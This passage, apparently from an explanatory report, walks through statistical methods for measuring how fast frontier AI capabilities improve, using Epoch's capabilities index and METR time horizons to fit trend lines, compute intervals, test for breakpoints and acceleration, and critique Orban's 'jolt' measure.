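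These versions can't show which field is improving fastest. Suppose models improved twice as fast in mathematics as in general. They would pass through the mathematics benchmarks within half as many general ECI points, so the joint fit would give those benchmarks twice the slope. Converting the scores back with the doubled slope would give the general pace again. Epoch warns against using these versions for long-term trends, although they can show a one-off jump or a company that has moved ahead in one field.

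### Weak evidence at both ends of the series

The index is more precise for some models than for others. In Epoch's September 2026 table, the 90% interval was 2.8 points wide for o1 but 5.1 for o1-mini, released three months earlier. It was 6.4 for Claude Fable 5, probably because few benchmarks remain on which a very strong model scores in the middle of the range. Data on models from before 2023 are so sparse that Ho and colleagues left those models out of their main analysis.

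Uncertainty about the early records is a particular problem for claims of acceleration, because those records set the baseline speed. Suppose the record rose from 125 to 133 in the first year and has since risen by 15 points a year. The slope ratio, the later speed divided by the earlier one, is 15/8, or 1.9. If the first score was 2 points too high, the early speed was 10 points a year and the ratio is 1.5. If it was 2 points too low, the early speed was 6 and the ratio is 2.5.

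Before trusting a bend in a joined series, an analyst should move the early records within their intervals and recalculate the ratio. The analyst should then refit the index using only benchmarks with mid-range scores from models on both sides of the bend. If the bend shrinks or disappears, much of it came from the change in benchmarks.

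## Measuring the speed of progress

The speed of progress is the slope of a straight line through the record series. Calculating it takes four steps.

1. Choose a window, the range of dates that the line will cover, for a reason that doesn't depend on the speed it produces.
2. Fit a straight line to the records in the window. If the scale is multiplicative, as with time horizons, take the logarithm of each score before fitting.
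3. Report the slope with an interval that shows how uncertain it is.
4. Extend the line past the last record and compare it with the records that come afterwards.

### Fitting the line

Epoch AI's September 2026 table lists 13 records set since the first reasoning models came out. The last two columns show the fitted line's value on each release date and the record's distance from it.

| Release date | Model | Record | Line | Difference |
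|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 12, 2024 | o1-mini | 136.64 | 137.30 | −0.66 |
| Dec 17, 2024 | o1 | 142.67 | 141.02 | +1.65 |
| Mar 31, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.63 | 145.06 | −0.43 |
| Apr 16, 2025 | o3 | 147.06 | 145.68 | +1.38 |
| Jun 10, 2025 | o3-pro | 147.51 | 147.82 | −0.31 |
| Aug 7, 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.00 | 150.07 | −0.07 |
| Oct 7, 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.29 | 152.44 | −2.15 |
| Nov 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.06 | 154.07 | −1.01 |
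| Dec 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | 154.96 | +0.11 |
| Feb 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.22 | 157.14 | −0.92 |
| Mar 5, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.55 | 158.23 | +0.32 |
| Apr 23, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 160.13 | +1.58 |
| Jun 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 161.95 | +0.53 |

The quickest estimate uses only the first and last records. The index gained 25.84 points in 635 days, which is 14.9 points a year. Epoch used a least-squares fit, which chooses the line that makes the sum of the squared differences in the last column as small as possible. The slope of that line is

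b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

Here t is a record's date in days since o1-mini, y is its score, and t̄ and ȳ are the averages over the 13 records, which are day 359 and 151.2 points. The numerator is 17,553 and the denominator is 452,049, so the slope is 0.0388 points a day, or 14.2 points a year.

The end-to-end rate is higher than the fitted rate because o1-mini was 0.66 points below the line and Fable 5 was 0.53 points above it. These two distances add 1.2 points to the gain, or about 0.7 points a year over 1.7 years. The fitted line also uses the eleven records in between, so an unusual score at either end affects it less. If the series had stopped at GPT-5.5 Pro, the end-to-end rate would have been 15.6 points a year and the fitted rate 14.0. If it had started at o1, the rates would have been 13.4 and 13.9.

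### The interval around the slope

The slope is uncertain partly because records scatter around the line. A standard formula turns this scatter into a standard error:

standard error of b = s / √Σ(t − t̄)²

The quantity s is the typical distance of a record from the line. It is calculated by dividing the sum of squared differences by 11, the number of records minus two, and taking the square root. In this series s is 1.16 points and the standard error of the speed is 0.63 points a year. With 11 degrees of freedom, a 90% interval extends 1.8 standard errors to each side, which gives a range of 13.1 to 15.3 points a year for the speed.

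That formula treats every score as exact, but the scores are estimates too. To account for this error, Epoch took 500 bootstrap versions of the index and recalculated the records in each one. It then fitted a line to each set of records and used the 5th and 95th percentiles of the 500 slopes as the ends of a 90% interval. A model that holds the record in the published table may not hold it in every version, so the interval also reflects uncertainty about which models belong in the series.

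The line accounts for 98% of the variation in the 13 records, but this is weaker evidence of steady progress than it looks, because a running maximum can only rise and a straight line fits almost any rising series well. A straight line accounts for about 94% of the variation even in a curve whose speed starts at zero and grows steadily. The differences from the line, in the last column, are more informative. Five of the six records from June 2025 to February 2026 were below the line, by between 0.1 and 2.2 points, and the last three records were all above it. That could be chance or a sign that the line should bend upward.

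### Choosing a window

Epoch's window starts with the first reasoning models. That is a sensible starting point, but Epoch already knew the scores when it chose it. In April 2026, Epoch had reported faster progress after those models arrived.

If the window starts with GPT-5 in August 2025, the eight remaining records give a speed of 16.7 points a year, with a 90% interval from 14.1 to 19.2 based on scatter alone. If it starts one record later, with GPT-5 Pro, the speed is 18.3, even though the two records are only 0.29 points and two months apart. GPT-5 Pro was further below the line than any other record, so starting the window there makes the climb look steeper.

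A short window therefore makes it easy to skew the measured speed, deliberately or by accident. An analyst measuring the current speed has good reason to use recent records, but should move the start of the window by one or two records in each direction and report the range of slopes. Showing that progress has accelerated requires a separate test, because a high speed in a short recent window isn't enough to establish it.

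### Doubling times

For a measure that grows exponentially, such as METR's time horizon, the line goes through the logarithms of the scores:

ln h = a + bt

The horizon h doubles every time bt grows by ln 2, which is about 0.693. The doubling time in days is therefore d = 0.693/b, and the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) each year.

A doubling time calculated from only two records is almost useless. Metavert lists a horizon of 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 12.0 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released 73 days later. That is 1.3 doublings, or one every 56 days. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, and across that interval the doubling time ranges from almost two years to 20 days.

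In January 2026, METR (2026) published doubling times fitted to many models over three time windows. The last column of the table shows when each trend would reach a 40-hour horizon, roughly a working week, starting from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026.

| Window | Doubling time | Doublings per year | Growth per year | 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 1.9 | 3.6 times | January 2027 |
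| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 2.8 | 6.9 times | September 2026 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 4.1 | 17.4 times | July 2026 |

All three trends correctly describe their windows. In the window since 2019, GPT-2 and other early models strongly affect the slope, because records far from the middle date influence it most. The window since 2024 leaves out those early models but contains fewer models overall, so each one matters more. The forecasts for a working month of 167 hours are even further apart, from January 2027 on the fastest trend to February 2028 on the slowest.

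Yearly growth factors exaggerate the difference between the windows. The trend since 2024 has 2.2 times as many doublings per year as the trend since 2019, but its yearly growth factor is almost five times as large. Doublings per year are the right figures to compare because they give the slope of the line.

METR has updated these figures. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its fitting method, which lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 14.5 hours to 12.0. The data file that Metavert read in October 2026 gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023 (95% interval 104 to 158 days), or growth by a factor of 7.1 a year (5.0 to 11.4). Dror Poleg's chart collection *Old/New*, which uses METR's results for 26 models, gives the same doubling time since 2023 and about 188 days for the whole series.

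The 129-day estimate is close to January's 130.8 days, even though the correction shortened some horizons and METR added stronger models in between. The estimate for the period since 2023 is therefore fairly stable, but it doesn't include the newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which have no horizon in the same file.

Converting an annual growth factor back into a doubling time helps to check claims in the press and on the web. Metavert says that horizons have grown about tenfold a year since 2024. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which implies a doubling time of 110 days. That is faster than METR's 129 days since 2023 but slower than its January figure for the period since 2024.

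The Epoch index provides a rough cross-check. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that 5 points on the index correspond to about one doubling of the time horizon. At 14.2 points a year, that makes 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 129 days. The exact match with the time-horizon estimate is luck, since the rule of thumb is approximate and the two measures cover different periods. They also include many of the same models, so the check is not fully independent. Still, the two speeds are compatible.

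### The prediction interval

The interval around a slope shows how well we know the average speed. Estimating where the next record will be requires a prediction interval, which is wider because a single record can be well above or below the line even when the line is exactly right.

Epoch builds its 90% prediction interval from the same 500 versions of the index. Each version d has its own fitted line, with intercept a_d and slope b_d, and its own scatter s_d around that line. For any date t, the line gives a central forecast, and the scatter spreads the forecast into a bell-shaped distribution (a Student t distribution, which has wider tails than the normal one because there are so few records). Epoch averages the 500 distributions:

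F(x) = (1/500) Σ F_ν((x − a_d − b_d t)/s_d)

F(x) is the chance that a new record on date t scores x or less, and F_ν is the Student t distribution for the number of records in that version. The interval runs from the score where F(x) is 5% to the score where it is 95%.

On September 3, 2026, the line through the published scores is at 165.3, and the interval runs from 162.0 to 170.8. The interval extends 5.5 points above the line but only 3.3 below, which suggests that most of the 500 lines were higher than this one. A likely reason is that random errors push up a running maximum, and the newest models have the largest errors.

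The method leaves out the uncertainty in the slope that comes from which models companies happened to release, because the 500 versions redraw the benchmark results but not the models. The usual formula for a prediction interval accounts for this by increasing the scatter term as the forecast moves away from the data. The term would be about 17% larger for September 3 and about 26% larger for January 1, 2027, so Epoch's interval is somewhat too narrow, and increasingly so for later dates.

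### Testing the line on later records

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, two days after Epoch took the data for its analysis. Epoch scored it at 167, which is 1.7 points above the line and well inside the interval. SentiSense's *GPT-6 Astra is cheaper than Anthropic's best, not smarter* reports a launch-day score of 169, up from a previous best of 163. That would put Astra 3.7 points above the line, still inside the interval.

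The line passed its first test, but the test was not hard. The interval was 8.8 points wide, or about seven and a half months of progress, so even a clear change in speed could have gone unnoticed. The steeper line through the records since GPT-5 gives 166.7 for the same date, which is closer to 167 than Epoch's 165.3. One record isn't enough to choose between 14.2 and 16.7 points a year. The two lines are only 1.4 points apart in September 2026, and the gap will take more than another year to reach half the width of the interval.

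The forecast also applies only to a new record on a given day. The standing record stays flat between releases while the line keeps rising. On September 2 the best score in Epoch's table was still Fable 5's 162.48, almost 3 points below the line. If no company had beaten that score, it would have fallen below the interval by September 17. A long wait for a new record should count as evidence against the trend, because otherwise a complete stop in progress would never contradict the forecast.

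Instead of waiting for new models, an analyst can hide the latest records and predict them from the earlier ones. A line fitted to the nine records up to December 2025 rises 13.1 points a year.

| Model | Forecast from earlier records | Actual score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 156.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.2 | 158.6 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.0 | 161.7 | +2.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 160.7 | 162.5 | +1.8 |

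The forecasts were good for half a year but mostly too low. Even the largest error is just inside a 90% interval based on the scatter of the nine records. This test is easier than a real forecast because Epoch used later results to help estimate the early scores.

The frontier has moved again since GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2, against 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 56.3% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. GPT-6.2 Astra, now one of the top two models on Epoch AI's index, came out on November 17, according to IBTimes UK. The line's value for that date is 168.2, with an interval from 164.6 to 174.3.

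Those numbers come from the edition before Epoch AI changed its method, so a fair test starts from the new edition of the table. The analyst fits a line to the new edition's records up to June 9, 2026, extends it to the autumn and compares it with the later scores from the same edition. Epoch AI's new method draws many plausible sets of scores, and the analyst can fit a line to each of them instead of using the 500 bootstrap versions.

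### Months ahead of trend

A distance from the line is easier to understand in time than in points. To convert it, divide the distance by the slope:

months ahead = 12 × (score − line) / slope

The trend line rises 14.2 points a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, which is 1.7 points above the line, so it was about 1.4 months ahead of trend. The line reaches 167 in mid-October. SentiSense's figure of 169 would put Astra 3.1 months ahead. GPT-5 Pro was 2.15 points below the line, or 1.8 months behind.

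The score's uncertainty converts to months in the same way. Fable 5 was half a month ahead of trend, but its 90% interval runs from 2.2 months behind to 3.2 months ahead, so a lead of a month or two usually doesn't mean much. The trend line should also be fitted without the model being measured, because each record pulls the line towards itself. Excluding Fable 5 puts the line 0.7 points below its score instead of 0.5.

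The measure also works for models that never held the record. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.33 in July 2026, when the trend line was at 163.39, so it was 5.1 months behind. The first record at or above its score was GPT-5.4 Pro's in March, which puts Kimi K3 4.4 months behind. The two methods differ because records arrive in steps, sometimes earlier and sometimes later than the trend line. The second method has the advantage of not depending on a fitted slope or on the scale.

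AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, used an older version of this measure. *Discontinuous progress in history: an update* (2020), by the group's Katja Grace, expresses the size of a sudden jump as the number of years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. The researchers found ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, that each equaled more than a century of earlier progress on some metric.

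By this measure, Astra is about 0.12 years ahead of the trend line. The size of the largest jump in the Epoch data depends on which trend we treat as the earlier one. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 8.4 points above Epoch's line for non-reasoning models. That line rose 6.4 points a year, so o1 was about 16 months ahead of it, but o1 was only 1.4 months ahead of the line for reasoning models.

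## Testing whether progress has accelerated

In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored far above the trend of earlier models. That could have been a one-off jump or the start of faster progress, and a high rate of progress over the following months is consistent with both. Telling them apart requires a test that compares several explanations on the same records.

### Three patterns that people call acceleration

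In a one-off jump, the record improves suddenly and then continues at its old speed. In a change of speed, it moves to a faster pace and stays there. In the third pattern, the speed keeps rising. The table shows an invented record for each pattern.

| Year | One-off jump | Faster steady speed | Rising speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 108 | 108 | 108 |
| 2 | 116 | 116 | 116 |
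| 3 | 132 | 132 | 132 |
| 4 | 140 | 148 | 156 |
| 5 | 148 | 164 | 188 |

Nobody could tell the three apart in year 3. Each has a formula in which t is time, b is the original speed and T is the date of the change.

- One-off jump: y = a + bt, plus a fixed amount J after T
- Faster steady speed: y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − T)
- Rising speed: y = a + bt + ct²

The term max(0, t − T) is zero before the date T and counts the years since T afterwards, so the speed is b before T and b + c after it. The patterns can also combine, as when a new kind of model arrives with a jump and then improves faster.

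### Fitting a breakpoint

Epoch AI tested the second pattern on its capabilities index, using data to December 2025.

1. It extended the index back to December 2021, letting models from before 2023 enter with three benchmark scores instead of four. The running maximum of the 149 models had 17 records, from DeepMind's Gopher to Gemini 3 Pro.
2. It picked 5,000 candidate dates for the break. All were between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the dates, which assumes that no break happened near either end.
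3. For each candidate, it fitted a line in two pieces that meet at that date, using least squares on both pieces at once.
4. It kept the date with the smallest sum of squared errors.

The best-fitting date for the change in slope was April 8, 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a slope ratio of 1.85. To test how stable these estimates were, Epoch repeatedly redrew its data set at random, with repeats allowed, and each time identified the records again and refitted the line. The 90% interval was 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and March 17, 2023 to August 19, 2024 for the date.

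The same method applied to METR's time horizons gave a break in October 2024 and a 40% speed-up. If horizons had been doubling every seven months, that would cut the doubling time to five.

April 2024 is only the date where the two fitted lines meet, so it need not correspond to any event. The method requires the lines to join, so it can't represent a jump. In Epoch's September 2026 table, the trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models were 4.7 points apart on September 12, 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. Their slopes differ by 7.8 points a year, so the lines cross about seven months earlier, in February 2024, when extended backwards. A jump in September followed by faster progress can therefore produce a bend in the spring, months before the change occurred.

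### How much the bend improves the fit

A two-piece line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more freedom. Two common scores correct for this by adding a penalty for each fitted quantity. For n records, k fitted quantities and a sum of squared errors called RSS, the formulas are

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

Lower values are better for both the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). AIC adds 2 for each extra parameter, and BIC adds 2.8 when there are 17 records. The sums of squared errors in the table come from refitting Epoch's published scores.

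| | Straight line | Two-piece line |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared errors | 237 | 138 |
| Fitted quantities | 2 | 4 |
| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 |

The two-piece line has the better AIC and BIC. The difference in AIC gives an evidence ratio of e^(difference/2), which is 13.5 here. The same conversion for BIC gives a Bayes factor of 5.7, so the two-piece line is about six times as likely as the straight one if both were equally likely beforehand.

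These ratios are too high, partly because 17 records are few for fitting a line with four fitted quantities. A standard correction for small samples, which also counts the scatter around the line as a fitted quantity, lowers the AIC ratio from 13.5 to about 2.

Searching for the best date also inflates the evidence. Random scatter around a straight line nearly always contains some stretch that looks like a bend, and a search over 5,000 dates will find it. Neighbouring dates give nearly the same line, so the 5,000 tries are far from independent, but the best of them still looks better than a date fixed in advance.

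Econometricians typically use the Quandt–Andrews test when the date of a bend was chosen after seeing the data. It is based on the ordinary F statistic, which divides the improvement in fit from adding the bend by the scatter that remains. For April 8, 2024, F is (237 − 138)/(138/14), or about 10. If Epoch had named that date before seeing the data, any value above 4.6 would count as significant at the 5% level. The Quandt–Andrews test calculates F at every candidate date and compares the largest value with a higher threshold. For a change in one coefficient, when the search leaves out 15% of the data at each end, that threshold is about 8.7 at the 5% level and 12.2 at the 1% level.

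The bend in Epoch's series therefore passes at 5% and fails at 1%. Even this is approximate, because Donald Andrews, who published the original thresholds in 1993, derived them for large samples without a trend. A more reliable check needs only a computer:

1. Fit a straight line to the 17 records and measure the scatter around it.
2. Generate thousands of artificial series with the same dates, the same line and random scatter of the same size.
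3. Run the whole search on each series and note its largest F.
4. Count how often that value is above 10. This share is the chance of finding so strong a bend when there is none.

Epoch reported that the two-piece line had the better AIC in 90% of 2,000 redrawn data sets and the better BIC in about 80%, which shows that the result doesn't depend on a single record. The 90% is not the probability that the bend is real, because the search for the best bend was repeated on each redrawn data set, which favors the two-piece line. Epoch also notes that it didn't compare the bend with smooth exponential growth, so the analysis can't distinguish a one-time change in speed from a continuous rise.

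### Comparing curves by their forecasts

Testing curves on data they weren't fitted to is another way to avoid favoring a curve just because it is flexible. Epoch AI tested eight curves this way in April 2026. One was a single straight line. Another, the "reasoning split", had separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, which allows both a jump and a change of speed. A third could have a breakpoint if BIC justified one. The other five steepened over time, ranging from a line with a slowly growing slope to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a fixed date.

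Epoch tested every curve with expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the earliest records and predicted the later ones, then added one record to the fitting window and repeated the process until the data ran out. Each time, it measured the errors on the next record and over the following 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had decided in advance to use the six-month errors as the main test.

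To illustrate the first round, we fit a straight line and a quadratic, the simplest curve with a rising speed, to five records in Epoch's September 2026 table. These run from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024.

| Later record | Actual score | Straight line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 136.6 | 129.2 | 133.8 |
| o1, December 2024 | 142.7 | 129.8 | 139.2 |
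| o3-pro, June 2025 | 147.5 | 130.9 | 152.1 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 162.5 | 133.2 | 191.7 |

Six months ahead, the quadratic is clearly better, with a typical error of 3.2 points against 10.5 for the straight line. A year ahead it is about five points too high, and two years ahead it is wrong by 29 points, as badly as the straight line. Neither curve fits what happened, which was a jump followed by a steady speed. The comparison depends heavily on the forecasting distance, so it helps that Epoch fixed it before comparing the curves.

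Epoch ran the comparison on four metrics: its general index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, its mathematics index and its index of the coding benchmark WeirdML. The reasoning split fit best on the first three, with reasoning models showing an initial jump and then improving two to three times as fast as non-reasoning ones. But several of the steepening curves fit nearly as well on individual metrics, and Epoch says it can't determine a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line fit best.

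To check how secure the rankings were, Epoch left out one record at a time and looked at whether a different curve ranked first. It counted any curve that did so in at least 5% of the trials among the best performers. Epoch describes this method as approximate, not a formal test.

The split also benefits from hindsight. Epoch's first window for the general index ended in June 2024, before any reasoning model had come out, so a forecaster at the time could not have drawn that line. The split's better performance is good evidence about what happened but weaker evidence that the method would catch the next change. Epoch allowed the five steepening curves to bend only upwards, so none of them could have represented a gradual slowdown.

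The agreement between the three metrics is also weaker evidence than three independent results would be. FrontierMath contributes to both the general index and the mathematics index, and all three metrics cover many of the same models. They also lean towards programming and mathematics. These fields suit reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, because a computer can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check.

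WeirdML could be a case of this. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a break. The result gives some reason to doubt that the speed-up was general, but it doesn't show that WeirdML progress stayed constant.

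The comparison also cannot identify the cause. Reasoning models, heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power when models are run all arrived within a few months of each other, so "reasoning" partly refers to all three.

### Two straight lines, and a weak baseline

In September 2026, Epoch AI reported gains of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. These are the slopes of two separate straight lines, which together form the second pattern with a jump added.

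Epoch classified every model up to and including GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as non-reasoning, except for seven named models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and every later model as reasoning. The non-reasoning line therefore continues for five months after o1-mini took the lead, and five of its ten records are models that never led overall, from the September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to GPT-4.5.

Those five models raise the earlier speed. The five that did lead overall, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, improved by only 2.3 points a year. With them as the baseline, the speed-up would look about six times as large as the old speed instead of about twice as large. Sorting by type therefore gives the more cautious answer.

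GPT-4 has an even larger effect. It was so far ahead in March 2023 that the record rose by only 0.3 points in the following year. A series therefore begins slowly if it starts with GPT-4, but not if it starts just after. The table shows how the choice of starting point changes the slope ratio.

| Records that set the earlier speed | Earlier speed | Later speed | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records since December 2021 (Epoch's breakpoint fit) | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
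| The same series from GPT-4 on, with the break kept at April 8, 2024 | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6.1 |
| Overall records from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 14.2 | 6.2 |
| Non-reasoning records from GPT-4 on (Epoch's September fit) | 6.4 | 14.2 | 2.2 |
| Non-reasoning records from Claude 3 Opus on | 10.8 | 14.2 | 1.3 |

The later speed stays between 14 and 16 points a year, while the earlier speed ranges from 2 to 11. Every version shows a speed-up, but its size depends mostly on how the analyst treats one model.

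The longest series is the most defensible because it averages over both GPT-4's jump and the slow year after it, but its trend still isn't steady. The record rose by 14.6 points in the first 97 days, 7.2 in the next year and 0.8 in the year after that. The early scores are also very uncertain, with a 90% interval from Epoch for GPT-3.5 that is 18 points wide. Epoch says that leaving out pre-2023 models doesn't substantially change its conclusions. There is still a speed-up without them, but the ratio in the table more than triples.

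### How soon a speed-up would show

The 2024 speed-up took months to become clear, and the width of the forecast interval gives a rough estimate of how long a new one would take to detect. On Epoch's line, a new record in September 2026 had to be about 5.5 points above trend to fall outside the 90% interval. If the speed doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the frontier would be that far above trend in about five months. If the speed rose by only a fifth, it would take about two years, or longer, since the interval widens with time.

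Ho and colleagues got more optimistic results in simulations, detecting a doubling of speed within two to three months. They generated artificial models whose capability suddenly began to rise faster and benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily, then ran the resulting scores through their index. They fitted a two-piece line to the best models and counted a speed-up as detected when the ratio of the slopes passed a threshold.

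The figure of two to three months assumes moderate noise and a speed-up in every model. Noise affected detection time most, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the speed-up made surprisingly little difference, with fourfold and eightfold speed-ups taking about as long to detect as a doubling.

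The method's main weakness is false alarms. In simulations where the speed never changed, it still reported a speed-up 38% of the time on average, and from 14% to 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the series. If real speed-ups occurred in one period out of ten and the method caught all of them, 100 periods would produce 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones, so less than a quarter of the alarms would be correct. The researchers call their method ad hoc. They recommend it for flagging possible speed-ups that other evidence can then confirm, and suggest borrowing better tests from time-series research.

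They also ran the method on real scores and found a break in April 2024, with a speed-up of 1.95 times. This is the best-documented acceleration in the field, but it fell just short of the twofold threshold they had set for flagging one.

### The dispute over a second acceleration

In spring 2026 some observers thought progress had sped up again. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and its much stronger Mythos model followed about two months later. Benjamin Todd set out the evidence in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and concluded that it was too early to tell.

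The benchmark evidence for acceleration was mixed. Anthropic calculates its own version of the capabilities index, which combines public and internal benchmarks, according to the unofficial summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. On that version, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. Outsiders estimated its score on Epoch's scale at about 161, which was roughly on trend. Todd guessed that the results differed because Anthropic's index includes more coding and Epoch's more mathematics.

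A commenter on the essay corrected this, pointing out that the estimate of 161 came from a chart by Ramez Naam that converted Anthropic's figure to Epoch's scale. The two results therefore came from the same data and couldn't reflect different benchmarks. Todd also noted that Anthropic had set the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130, while Epoch uses the June version, which made Anthropic's scores too high. Epoch puts the two versions 4.3 points apart. If Anthropic kept GPT-5 at 150, its scale would stretch every distance above GPT-5 by about 27%.

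Todd considered four explanations for a real lead on coding tasks.

- It could be a fluke, or Anthropic catching up after lagging on the index.
- Anthropic could have made an unusually large increase in training compute, which it can't repeat at the same rate. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model.
- Models could be learning general skills of planning and correcting errors, so that a model able to finish tasks of several weeks could soon finish tasks of several months.
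- AI could be making Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

He found the first two most plausible. Another commenter argued against the third by analogy, saying that a junior developer who becomes good at tasks of several weeks doesn't automatically match a senior developer at planning a project of several years.

Revenue seemed to offer separate evidence of acceleration. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. But total revenue can accelerate even when each company grows at a constant rate. If one company earns 20 and grows 3.5 times a year, while another earns 5 and grows 10 times a year, their total grows 4.8 times in the first year and 6.2 times in the second, because the faster-growing company makes up more of it. Todd thought the crucial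 question was whether Anthropic would keep its growth rate once it was the larger company or slow to OpenAI's.

He also named benchmark results that could settle the matter, including whether the next one or two big releases would be above trend on Epoch's index. GPT-5.5 Pro in April and Claude Fable 5 in June were 2.7 and 1.8 points above a line fitted to the records up to December 2025. That put them about two and a half months and one and a half months ahead of trend, so the lead shrank. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did not set records, and each was about two points below Epoch's later trend line.

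The breakpoint test also gives mixed results. For the 13 records from o1-mini to Fable 5, the best-fitting break is at the end of October 2025, with progress of 12.7 points a year before it and 17.4 after. The bent line has a slightly better AIC (5.2 against 5.6), but the straight line has a better BIC (6.8 against 7.4). The F statistic is 4.1, below the threshold of 5.0 for a date chosen in advance, and the true threshold is higher because the test searches for the best date. Progress may have sped up by about a third from late 2025, but the records up to June 2026 aren't enough to distinguish this from chance.

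GPT-6 Astra's score didn't settle the question either. For early September 2026, the bent line predicts 167.1 and the straight line 165.3. Epoch first scored Astra at 167, but Jaeho Lee's later breakdown, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives 166. The breakdown also complicates Todd's advice to watch coding, because Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

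METR's time horizon, Todd's favourite single benchmark, had too few long tasks to measure Mythos precisely. He had estimated that Mythos would have a 50% horizon of around 40 hours, but the longest task in the suite took 30 hours. METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours, which is compatible with his estimate and with a much lower one.

The test can include Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which now lead the index, only if the whole series is rebuilt from Epoch AI's new edition.

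## Measuring jerk, the change in acceleration

Even a clear second acceleration would not show whether jerk is positive, meaning that acceleration is itself increasing. That could happen if better AI sped up AI research. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that such a feedback loop could make a quantity's growth rate rise as the quantity grows. In the extreme case, hyperbolic growth, the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date.

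### Orban's "jolt"

Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, proposes that AI capabilities have positive jerk, which he calls a jolt. He defines two measures for a capability curve C:

J = C'''/C

J_N = C'''C/(C'C'')

J is the jerk divided by the current level of capability. J_N has no units and is easier to understand as (C'''/C'')/(C'/C), the percentage growth rate of the acceleration divided by the percentage growth rate of capability.

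Orban's procedure for detecting a jolt has four steps.

1. Smooth the scores to reduce noise.
2. Fit a curve to the smoothed scores.
3. Calculate the curve's first three derivatives.
4. Test whether the jerk is significantly above zero.

He tried the procedure on simulated series, some with a jolt and some without.

| Noise | Jolts detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5% |
| Medium | 92% | 8% |
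| High | 85% | 15% |

The paper gives no numbers for the three noise levels, so readers can't tell which row applies to a real benchmark. The false-alarm rate also triples as noise grows, which is a warning sign because a well-calibrated significance test would keep that rate fixed and miss more real effects instead. If one series in ten had a real jolt, 100 series at high noise would produce, on average, 8.5 correct alarms and 13.5 false ones.

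Orban acknowledges that empirical validation must wait for suitable data. Even his example based on AgentBench, a benchmark for AI agents, uses simulated scores, although *Research & Code Repository* (Orban, 2025) describes it as an application to data on agent capabilities.

Days after publishing the paper, Orban declared the jolting hypothesis confirmed. Jolting Technologies' *Jolting Hypothesis Confirmed* (2025) relies on a social media post about METR's time horizons, whose doubling time had dropped from seven months to four. But a single switch from one steady doubling time to another would produce the same two doubling times. As of April 2026, Orban's site had no newer post.

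### Testing the definitions on known curves

Orban uses "superexponential" for any growth with a positive third derivative. That is too broad, because a plain exponential, C = e^(kt), also has a positive third derivative, k³C. A time horizon that doubles every seven months has a J of 1.7 per year cubed, and one that doubles every four months has a J of 9. Both doubling times are constant, so J mostly measures how fast an exponential grows.

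J_N is better at separating the curves.

| Curve | J_N | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Power law t^p | (p − 2)/p | lengthens |
| t³ | 0.33 | lengthens |
| t¹⁰ | 0.8 | lengthens |
| Exponential | 1 | constant |
| Hyperbola 1/(T − t) | 3 | shrinks |

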